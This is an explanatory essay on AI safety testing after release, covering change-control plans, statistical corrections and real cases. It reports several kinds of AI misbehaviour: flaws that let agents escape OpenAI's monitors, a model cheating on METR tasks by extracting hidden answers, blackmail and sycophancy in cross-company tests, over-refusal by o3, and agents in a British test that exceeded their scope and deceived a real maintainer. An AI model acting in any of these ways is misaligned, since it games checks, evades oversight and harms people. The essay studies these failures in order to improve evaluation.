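FDA staff review the plan as part of the application to sell the device. If they authorise it, the company can later retrain the program, run the tests in the protocol and release the update without a new submission. If the new version misses a required score, the company cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may require a new application.

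The manufacturer saves months, and the FDA gives up less than it might seem, because its reviewers examine the pass marks before anyone knows how the new version will score. The company therefore cannot lower them to pass a disappointing update. But this requires someone to describe the change and measure its effects in advance, which is feasible for a program with one job and a known rate of missed strokes.

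Juniper's maker could write a similar plan for the browser, with the 46 evaluations and a pass mark for each. It would have much more trouble planning for retraining, because a general chatbot has thousands of uses and new weights could affect all of them. No regulator approves such plans for general-purpose models. The closest equivalent in the EU Code is a forecast in the Model Report, which must describe in broad terms how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in ability and behaviour. Even if the developer has forecast a material change, Measure 7.6 requires it to reassess that change before release.

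### Three changes to Grok

All these rules depend on a developer controlling what goes into its product. In 2025, xAI had to explain three times why it had not controlled what went into its chatbot, Grok.

In February, users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval.

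On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review of prompt changes and, without authorisation, changed the prompt to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock.

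In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that fed into the Grok account on X. The update was live for 16 hours and restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. It removed the old code and restructured the system.

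xAI did not blame new weights for any of these incidents. A developer that reruns its safety tests only after retraining would have run none before any of the three changes. The first two also got past the log. A policy that tells staff to seek approval is a weak defence against someone who doesn't seek it, so the software itself should refuse to load a prompt without a recorded approval. In July, the trouble came from old instructions that xAI had not removed. A complete inventory of the live system should have included them.

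xAI could probably have caught the May and July failures with an inexpensive test that replayed a few hundred recent posts through the whole system before each change went live, because both failures showed up quickly in everyday replies. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious edits, but this helps only if the published prompt is the one that is running.

### Testing OpenAI's monitors while they changed

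A developer can also change a system while outsiders are assessing it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, 2026 to examine how it monitors the AI agents its staff use. CNA reported in October that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on devices that never left the building.

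METR's researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. Another potentially allowed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and do anything that the person running it had permission to do. Two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. The researchers also estimated that, even if the monitors had worked perfectly, they would have covered only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

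OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system throughout the exercise, so the evaluators assessed it as it existed on and before July 21. Fixing a date was the right decision because if they had tested one part in July and another in August, their report could have described a version of the system that never existed.

The drawback is that the results started to go out of date before the evaluators had left. In its November account of its safety reviews, OpenAI says monitoring covers all internal deployments that use tools. If so, the estimate of 75% to 94% no longer applies. It is less clear that the vulnerabilities are gone. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and OpenAI's assurance does not cover weaknesses elsewhere. Each patch also changes the system, and could fail to fix the vulnerability or introduce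 another.

Outsiders have little other information to rely on. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

Checking the patches should be quick because the evaluators already know how the attacks work. They could repeat each attack against the current system, try a few variations, and estimate the coverage again. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes monitoring systems among the subjects for outside evaluators. METR should ask for these repeat tests before the scope of its broader assessment is settled.

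## How added tests can distort the result, and how to prevent it

People usually add tests to a finished assessment because they suspect a fault that nobody checked for, or because the system failed a test and they hope it will pass another. Checking for enough faults will eventually produce a false alarm about a sound system, and retesting a failure often enough will eventually let a dangerous system pass. A company can make both mistakes with the same model, and they don't cancel out.

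### Looking for new faults

Most safety tests are noisy, so a sound system sometimes fails one by bad luck. Suppose Juniper's maker sets the limit for each test so that a sound system fails 5% of the time. If its staff add twenty independent tests and Juniper is sound, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Added tests can distort the result even if nobody cheats. Twenty engineers could each run one sensible test, and only the one who got an alarm would write to the head of safety. It would look to her like a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. She can't interpret the alarm until she knows about the other nineteen tests.

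The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each is held to 0.25% instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm drops back to just under 5%. But the correction also makes real faults harder to detect. A test that would catch a fault 80% of the time at the 5% level would typically catch it only about 37% of the time at the 0.25% level. This is a poor trade-off for a safety team, because a false alarm may take a few days to check, while a missed fault may hurt someone.

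The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It uses each test's p-value, which here is the chance that a sound system would do at least as badly as this one did. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.4%, 2%, 3% and 40%. Staff sort them from smallest to largest and compare them in turn with one, two, three and four quarters of 5%, which are 1.25%, 2.5%, 3.75% and 5%. They find the last result within its limit, then flag it and everything before it. Here they would flag three tests, while Bonferroni would flag only one. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a paper on AI housing recommendations, describes a plan to apply this correction within groups of outcomes fixed beforehand.

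Fixing the groups of tests is important because a correction can also hide a failure. With twenty tests, the Bonferroni limit is 0.25%, so a p-value of 0.2% counts as an alarm. A company that disliked this result could add ten trivial tests, which would lower the limit to 0.17%, and declare the alarm insignificant. Staff should therefore judge the planned tests against the limit set by the number of tests in the plan, and give later tests a separate allowance for false alarms.

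The company can often do better by keeping the 5% limit and following each alarm with one confirmation test on new prompts. Twenty tests of a sound system produce one false alarm on average, and only one in twenty of those will fail the confirmation too. The chance of a confirmed false alarm is again just under 5%, but the company now catches the fault from the earlier example 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), compared with 37% under Bonferroni. If Juniper is sound, this requires about one extra test. However, the company has to allow exactly one confirmation and report both results, because a team with unlimited confirmations can dismiss almost any alarm by retesting until the system passes.

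### Retesting until the system passes

Suppose Juniper, in its present state, passes only 20% of runs of the long-conversation test. The chance that it fails five runs in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a manager who allows five attempts has a 67% chance of getting a pass. With ten attempts, the chance is 89%. If he reports only the last run, readers will think that Juniper passed.

He may have a plausible reason for each new attempt, such as a slow server or a prompt that seemed unfair. But he probably wouldn't have looked for these problems if Juniper had passed.

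Drug manufacturers had this problem long before AI developers did. A laboratory measures how much active ingredient is in a sample from a batch of tablets. If the result is outside the permitted range, the batch may be bad or the chemist may have made a mistake. The US government sued the manufacturer Barr Laboratories over how it handled such results, among other practices, and Judge Alfred Wolin ruled in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* in February 1993.

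When Barr couldn't explain a failed chemical test, two more analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch when the average was in range. With a permitted range of 90% to 110% of the labelled strength, a batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91% would pass. Wolin rejected the procedure. Barr's own statistician had testified that two passing retests do not justify discarding a failing result, and Wolin did not accept other firms' use of the procedure as a defence.

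He also rejected the government's strictest position, that any single result outside the range means the batch has failed. A company could investigate and retest, as long as its procedure specified when testing had to end. It also needed enough passes to outweigh the failure. Wolin thought three passes out of four, or five out of six, would be too few and seven out of eight might be enough, but he declined to set one number for every case.

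The government asked for the recall of fifteen batches, and Wolin ordered twelve. One was a batch of aspirin with codeine. Among the first ten tablets that Barr tested, one contained 64.8% of the labelled amount of codeine, below the outer limit of 75%. Barr tested fifty more, found nothing wrong with them, and released the batch. But the test was meant to find variation in dose between tablets, and the fifty good results didn't make the bad tablet safe. Wolin spared another batch because Barr had investigated thoroughly and found that its analysts hadn't followed the test procedure.

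According to Pink Sheet's *QUALITY CONTROL LAB DATA MUST BE RETAINED BY PHARMACEUTICAL FIRMS*, the FDA included parts of the ruling in its guide for laboratory inspectors the same year. In its current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the agency calls repeating a test until it passes "testing into compliance". It advises manufacturers to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it after seeing the results. If the laboratory finds no error in the original test, it has no scientific basis for replacing a failure with a later pass, and it should report both. Anyone who wants to exceed the maximum must first write a protocol and have the company's quality unit approve it.

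The FDA accepts that a company can sometimes release a batch after an unexplained failure. In its example, the permitted range begins at 90%, the original result is 89.5%, and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a full investigation finds nothing wrong with the batch or how the company made it, the quality unit might conclude that the original result was misleading. Seven of the eight results pass, the proportion Wolin thought might be enough.

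After the company has rejected a batch, the FDA doesn't limit further tests to find out why it failed. AI developers should do the same. Juniper's engineers should be free to rerun a failed conversation as many times as they need to learn what went wrong, as long as nobody counts those runs towards a pass.

Discarding a failed test result is even harder to justify for a chatbot than for a chemical sample. Two measurements of the same well-mixed powder should agree, so a large difference suggests that somebody made a mistake. A chatbot can answer the same prompt safely one time and dangerously the next without any error in the testing.

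### Stopping when the result looks right

A team can get a similar distortion from a single test by adding data until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the June version of Juniper fails at a different rate from the old one. She runs a hundred conversations on each, checks whether the difference is significant at the 5% level, and runs another hundred on each if it isn't, up to five hundred. If the two versions are equally safe, she will still find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time. With five separate tests, the chance of at least one such result would be 23%. Her figure is lower because each check includes all the earlier data, but it rises with more checks. With ten it is about 19%, and with no limit she would eventually find a "significant" difference.

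A manager who wants the system to pass can distort the result by ending the test as soon as the failure rate drops below the limit.

People who run clinical trials have to look early, because a treatment may be harming patients. They use alpha spending, where "alpha" is the total false-alarm rate that they are willing to accept. They treat it as a budget and decide beforehand how much to spend at each look. Here are two common ways to keep the total at 5% over five equally spaced looks:

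| Look | Same standard each time | Very strict at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Each column adds up to more than 5% because the looks share data, so their false alarms overlap. The strict version leaves the last look almost as powerful as an ordinary test, but it stops early only if the result is overwhelming. The even version is usually better for a product that people are already using, because it can stop the test at the first look for a moderately serious fault.

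A developer could also reserve part of the budget for tests that nobody has thought of yet. Juniper's maker might allot four percentage points to its planned tests and keep one for later additions. The first added test would get 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and so on, halving each time. The total would stay below 5% however many tests people added. But the tenth added test would get about 0.001%, a threshold that a test of ordinary size would hardly ever meet, even if Juniper had a real fault.

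### Adding a batch with e-values

E-values deal with this problem by letting evidence accumulate. An e-value is a score for the evidence against a claim, calculated so that its average is at most 1 if the claim is true.

An e-value can be thought of as the payout from a $1 bet against a claim. Suppose Juniper's maker claims that Juniper gives way in no more than 1% of long conversations. An engineer bets $1 against this, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. If the claim is true, her average payout is at most $1, so her chance of getting back $20 or more is at most 1 in 20. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject the claim at the 5% level.

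Suppose she suspects that the real rate is 2%. Each failure multiplies her money by 0.02/0.01, or 2, and each safe conversation multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or a little under 0.99. She runs 210 conversations and sees six failures:

2⁶ × (0.98/0.99)²⁰⁴ ≈ 8

This is short of 20, so she stakes the whole $8 on another hundred conversations and sees three failures:

2³ × (0.98/0.99)⁹⁷ ≈ 3

8 × 3 = 24

She can now reject the claim, although neither batch would have been enough on its own. She ran the second batch because of how the first turned out, which would invalidate an ordinary test but does no harm here. If the claim is true, the second bet can't be expected to make money whatever happened in the first, so the product of the two results still averages at most 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long she plays.

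The result is valid only under certain conditions:

- She must choose the multipliers for each batch before she sees any of its results.
- She needs new conversations for each batch, and the odds must still be fair given everything she has already seen. If she writes twenty near-copies of one prompt, she can't count them as twenty separate bets.
- Both batches must test the same claim about the same version of Juniper, with the same scoring rule.
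- She must include every batch. If the second had scored 0.5, her total would have dropped to 4, and she couldn't have left it out.

Once the total has reached 20, the company can't cancel the alarm by ordering more batches to bring it down again.

In exchange for this flexibility, e-values need more evidence than an ordinary test. If the engineer had planned an ordinary test of exactly 210 conversations, six failures would have been enough, since a system with a true rate of 1% would produce six or more only about 2% of the time. An ordinary test is therefore better for a benchmark of fixed size, but after sign-off, when nobody knows how many more batches people will want, the flexibility is usually worth the extra evidence. A low e-value doesn't show that Juniper is safe. To show that, the engineer would have to win a separate bet against the claim that it fails more than 1% of the time.

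### When one failure is enough

A critic could object that these calculations don't matter for the worst harms. If Juniper writes a working recipe for a nerve agent, it is able to write one, whether it did so on the first test or the ten-thousandth.

This is correct. The 64% figure applies to alarms that a sound system can set off by chance, and a sound system doesn't produce a working recipe. Nobody should require a corrected p-value before acting on such a recipe, or average it with 9,999 refusals. Wolin treated the weak codeine tablet similarly.

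But somebody has to verify the failure, and false alarms can return at that stage. If an automated grader wrongly marks one safe answer in a thousand as dangerous, a company that runs 10,000 prompts will get about ten false flags and perhaps one real one. A specialist has to read all eleven answers, decide whether each recipe would work, and check that each answer came from the released version with its usual safeguards on.

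Rerunning the prompt is a bad way to check whether a dangerous answer was a glitch. If the prompt produces such an answer once in 200 tries, twenty reruns will all be safe about 90% of the time. A manager who treated those twenty safe answers as proof that the original was a glitch would be testing into compliance.

A single verified failure is also very weak evidence of how common the problem is. One failure in a hundred attempts may justify taking the product down, while one in ten million may require a better filter. It can't support a comparison either, because a tester who attacks Juniper ten times as hard as a rival chatbot will probably find more failures in Juniper even if the two are equally safe. The corrections therefore still apply to failure rates, comparisons between versions, and claims that a repair has worked. With the nerve agent, the company can act immediately and estimate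 the rate afterwards, but its response to rude jokes depends mostly on the rate.

### Choosing how to score after seeing the answers

An evaluator can also change a result without running another test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

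| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. An evaluator could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate to reassure people, or only the 270-hour estimate to frighten them.

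METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust. Its standard rule kept it from choosing a favourite afterwards, and the other two figures showed readers how much the result depended on that rule. But a rule can't make up for missing information. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and it could apply its rules only to the cheating it had detected. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The cheating was also a finding about the model's behaviour, however METR counted it.

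Evaluators are right to change the scoring, even after the plan is fixed, if it produces wrong numbers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, a bug in the scoring code created a false gap of 48 percentage points on one measure, and a missing formatting step made the epistemic humility score appear to be zero. The researchers found both problems by reading the raw answers beside their scores. But people look harder for bugs in results they dislike, so a team that repairs its scoring code should rescore everything the bug could have affected, including the passes, and publish the old and new figures together.

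### Writing the plan down beforehand

The usual protection against all these distortions is preregistration. Before collecting any data, researchers record what they will test, how they will score it and how they will decide, ideally in a public registry that dates the entry. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on standard reporting of AI evaluations, proposes that evaluators register their thresholds, decision rules, allowed deviations and expected results, and check that the test items and scoring code work.

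In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the EU, calls preregistration best practice. Under its version, evaluators must draft and approve a report of the results before setting up the model for testing. The Network also recommends splitting the test items into three non-overlapping sets. Evaluators use two to five items to explore, 70% to 80% to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. They record every setting they tried and discarded, and label each run as debugging, development or final. The labels make it harder for a company to pass off a bad final result as a debugging run.

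For Juniper, the engineer can therefore use the two customer transcripts to design her test but shouldn't count them in its result. She started investigating because those conversations had failed, so including them would raise the failure rate.

The Network built on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST opened the draft for comment from January to March 2026. Both documents cover automated tests, and the Network's guidance excludes red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. The long-conversation test measures how Juniper tends to behave, so the guidance doesn't cover it, and it wouldn't cover many other tests that people add after sign-off. The same habits would still help, but no one should assume that an official standard for late safety tests exists.

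Recent papers that preregistered AI evaluations, or intended to, show what happens to such plans in practice. The clearest record is in *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information. Its table compares each registered analysis with what the researchers actually ran. They had planned to apply a detailed scoring method to every response in the main study and to exclude pilot data. In the end, they scored only 245 of the 3,600 main responses this way, and the other 540 of their 785 scores came from a pilot. This is a large departure, but the table lets readers see it quickly and decide how much to trust the result.

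A public date is much better evidence of when a plan was written than a private one. The main plan for *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on Norwegian law, was public before any model ran. The detailed protocol was saved locally ten seconds before the first logged attempt and published the next day, along with the list of models. The paper lists eight dated amendments and thirteen deviations. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* reports that its planned preregistration was never filed, and that readers have to rely on the dated history of the project's files.

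Researchers can keep a late discovery and still report it honestly. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a paper about checks on benchmarks, reports two problems found after its plan was registered. It labels every analysis that followed those discoveries as exploratory, so readers know that the data suggested the idea and can't also confirm it. The paper also omits a planned check by human reviewers and withdraws the claims that would have needed it.

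Other deviations do more damage. *Safety Under Scaffolding* registered a second phase with fresh data, then reused 600 questions from its main dataset. An engineer who did that with e-values would be betting on results she might already know. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, lists its smaller deviations in a dated register that readers have to request. The paper reports that they make no meaningful difference, but it would be better to publish the register so readers can judge.

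These plans let people change their minds but made the changes visible, which is more realistic than preventing changes and probably more useful. An evaluator can do the same for a set of tests it reuses. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the task suite that it later used for GPT-5.6 Sol and stated that it had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Readers therefore know to account for these changes when they compare old and new scores.

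If a developer published its plan, attackers could study the questions and future models could train on them. The developer can instead keep the plan private and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. An auditor who later sees the plan can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

### Deciding in advance what a failed added test triggers

A preregistered test is still of limited use if the company can decide afterwards that failing it doesn't matter. Before the engineer runs her three hundred long conversations, Juniper's maker should therefore add a dated amendment to its test plan. It could be a single page:

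1. The reason for the test is two customer transcripts, and nobody has run any other long conversations since sign-off.
2. The test has three hundred new conversations. Juniper fails a conversation if it gives usable instructions at any point, and two people who don't know which version they are reading will judge the answers.
3. Seven or more failures count as a failed test. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would have that many only about 3% of the time.
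4. If the test fails, the head of safety reopens the release decision within two working days.
5. If a specialist verifies even one working recipe for a weapon capable of mass casualties, the company restricts Juniper that day, without waiting for the remaining conversations.
6. The company may repeat the test only if it documents a fault in how it ran the original, and it reports both results.

Anyone who departs from the page writes down the date, the reason, and whether they had already seen any results. The last matters most, because someone who has seen results may be making the change to get the result they want rather than to correct a mistake.

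The company should also report the added test separately from the planned ones. Juniper passed all 1,000 of its original short prompts but failed 9 of the 300 long conversations. If the company pooled the results, it could report a failure rate of 0.7%, which would be too high for short prompts and far too low for long conversations, where the measured rate is 3%. It could lower the pooled rate further by adding more short prompts. When the long conversations are reported separately, their nine failures are three more than the amendment allows, so the head of safety has two working days to reopen her decision.

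## What tests added after sign-off have found

Juniper's nine failures are invented, but developers and outside testers have found real faults in models that customers were already using. Four cases have enough public detail to establish what the developer had approved, what happened afterwards, and whether anyone changed a decision.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks made before the rollout. Staff ran standard test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. They also ran safety evaluations, mostly concerning malicious users, that could block a launch. Experienced model designers talked to the model, and a small number of customers tried it. The test results generally looked good, and the customers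 seemed to like the new version.

Some of the expert testers felt the model was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or the user's own interests, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process included no test for it. The company gave its good quantitative results more weight than the unease of a few testers.

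The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. That night, staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore withdrew the update before its release process included a test for sycophancy.

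OpenAI then promised to add such a test. It also promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or the testers' judgement and the customer trial looks good. The second promise probably matters more than the new test, because in April OpenAI's testers had already warned it and no rule required it to act.

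The first public scores appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* in August 2025. In an offline test, staff gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw a sycophantic reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

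These figures don't show whether the test would have stopped the April update, because OpenAI ran the test on the GPT-4o in service in August, not the version it had withdrawn. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. A model trained that way may learn to satisfy the grader as well as to flatter people less, so the trials with real users are better evidence of improvement than the offline scores.

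The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately would probably have missed this. Staff tested the combination, but their evaluations didn't measure sycophancy.

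### Emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it wrote in the system card that it was still developing evaluations for emotional dependency and mental distress, which were hard to measure partly because such conversations seemed to be rare. After the launch, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations. It said it was working on improvements, including to its safeguards in long conversations.

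OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) presents two new evaluations. One measures how often a model avoids answers that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The other does the same for conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Each contains more than a thousand difficult conversations, and a language model grades the answers. OpenAI ran both on the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model, which was released before the tests existed, and on the version that replaced it on October 3.

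OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published the same day as the addendum, adds estimates from real use:

| Measure | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, August model | 27.3% | 50.7% |
| Acceptable answers, October model | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Fall in unacceptable answers on the test | About 90% | About 95% |
| Estimated fall in real use | 65% | About 80% |
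| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% |

OpenAI built these tests, like the set it later used on GPT-5.4 Thinking, around cases its models already handled badly, so the August scores don't mean that ChatGPT mishandled nearly three-quarters of conversations with people in a mental-health crisis. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates the improvement, which may be one reason the fall is smaller in real use. Even so, 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users is about 700 people in every million, so a test of a rare kind of conversation can still concern many people.

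OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate answers. They found 39% fewer undesired answers on mental health than GPT-4o had given, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These percentages can't be compared directly with those in the table, which use the August model as the baseline. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a difference of a point or two between models probably doesn't mean much.

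OpenAI also repeated many of its older tests on the October model. Most scores improved, but the rate of wrong answers on a set of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. The company would have missed that increase if it had run only the two new tests.

OpenAI had already described the problem in August, but the late tests measured it and let the company check its fix. OpenAI changed the model and added both tests to its standard set for future releases.

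The next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, came a few weeks later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), it did slightly worse than the October model on both tests, though better than the August one. Early measurements with real users suggested a small improvement on mental health and a small decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating. That is defensible for a small drop on deliberately hard cases, but the company didn't say how low a score on these tests would have to be to delay a launch.

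### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic took part because companies do much of this testing privately and publish the results late or never, which lets blind spots develop, and because no single team can think of every useful scenario.

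Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so the other could see how the models themselves would behave. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary user of ChatGPT or Claude would have encountered.

For its main test, Anthropic had an AI agent play the user and invent unusual situations. It averaged its scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model graded the conversations, usually without being told which model had been tested. In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) used 13 scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave and then lie about it, and ran each one 100 times. One gave the agent an impossible programming task to see whether it would claim to have finished. OpenAI also tested how well the models resisted attempts to get around their refusals, followed instructions in the right order of priority, and answered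 factual questions without looking anything up.

Anthropic's most worrying results involved GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When the system prompt encouraged it, both often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including some about weapons and illegal drugs, usually after only a direct request. o3 was much more cautious, although it wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

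Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy. The worst cases involved simulated users who seemed delusional. A model would typically push back at first and suggest getting help, then start encouraging the user a few turns later. Bowman and colleagues saw this in all six models, but most often in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's October tests cover much the same failure, and Anthropic had sent OpenAI its results before the two companies published on August 27.

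OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. The models matched or beat OpenAI's best models at protecting secrets in a system prompt, but seemed somewhat weaker at resisting disguised requests for forbidden content. After reading a large selection of the apparent failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader accounted for most of that gap.

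The exercise is good evidence that certain behaviours exist but poor evidence about which company's models are safer. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models with tools it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with them in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had designed most of its 13 scenarios to make its own smaller models fail. When Anthropic used a second automated tester, which worked without a list of scenarios, o3 looked no more resistant to misuse than the Claude 4 models.

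Neither company reported reopening a release decision. OpenAI wrote that the results largely matched problems it was already working on, and pointed to progress in GPT-5, which was released before the findings. Anthropic reported that its next model, Opus 4.1, was significantly better on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy, and that recent changes to its system prompts should also help, but it didn't credit the exercise with any of this. Doing nothing drastic was reasonable, since Anthropic judged that none of the models was egregiously misaligned. The clearest benefit was that each company learned where its own tests had been too narrow or hard to run on another company's model.

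### Agents that left the scope of a British test

By July 2026, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) included both in a routine comparison of an existing cyber range with a new one. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI was not looking for deception. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to see the most the models could do.

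AISI ran the challenge 122 times on seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant for other AI systems. The agents had open internet access, so they didn't need to break out of their sandboxes, and none did. AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive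 behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

Mythos 5 behaved this way in nine of 43 runs (21%), but that is not a reliable estimate of how often it does so, even in this test. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The runs also weren't independent, because some later agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier one had left for them. The clean runs from the other five models are weak evidence too, because each model had only about nine on average, far too few to rule out similar behaviour.

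The test was also partly at fault. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside its scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told. These faults only partly excuse the agents, since some behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

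The activity began on July 25, and an alert about unusual network traffic exposed it on July 28. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines involved within about an hour of the alert. It has since decided to require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that every task is solvable, and searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

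AISI does not report that Anthropic or OpenAI changed a release decision because of the incident. The incident may have contributed to Anthropic's higher rating of alignment risk that September, but Anthropic's own three incidents might have been enough on their own.

### Whether the risks were already known

Most of these risks were documented before sign-off. In August 2024, a year before GPT-5, Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024) quoted the GPT-4o system card, in which OpenAI described early testers using language that might indicate they were forming connections with the model. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, links to research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT, including a randomised trial. The table compares what was public with what the developers had written or discussed at the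 time of release.

| Case and date of release | Known in published work? | Known to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
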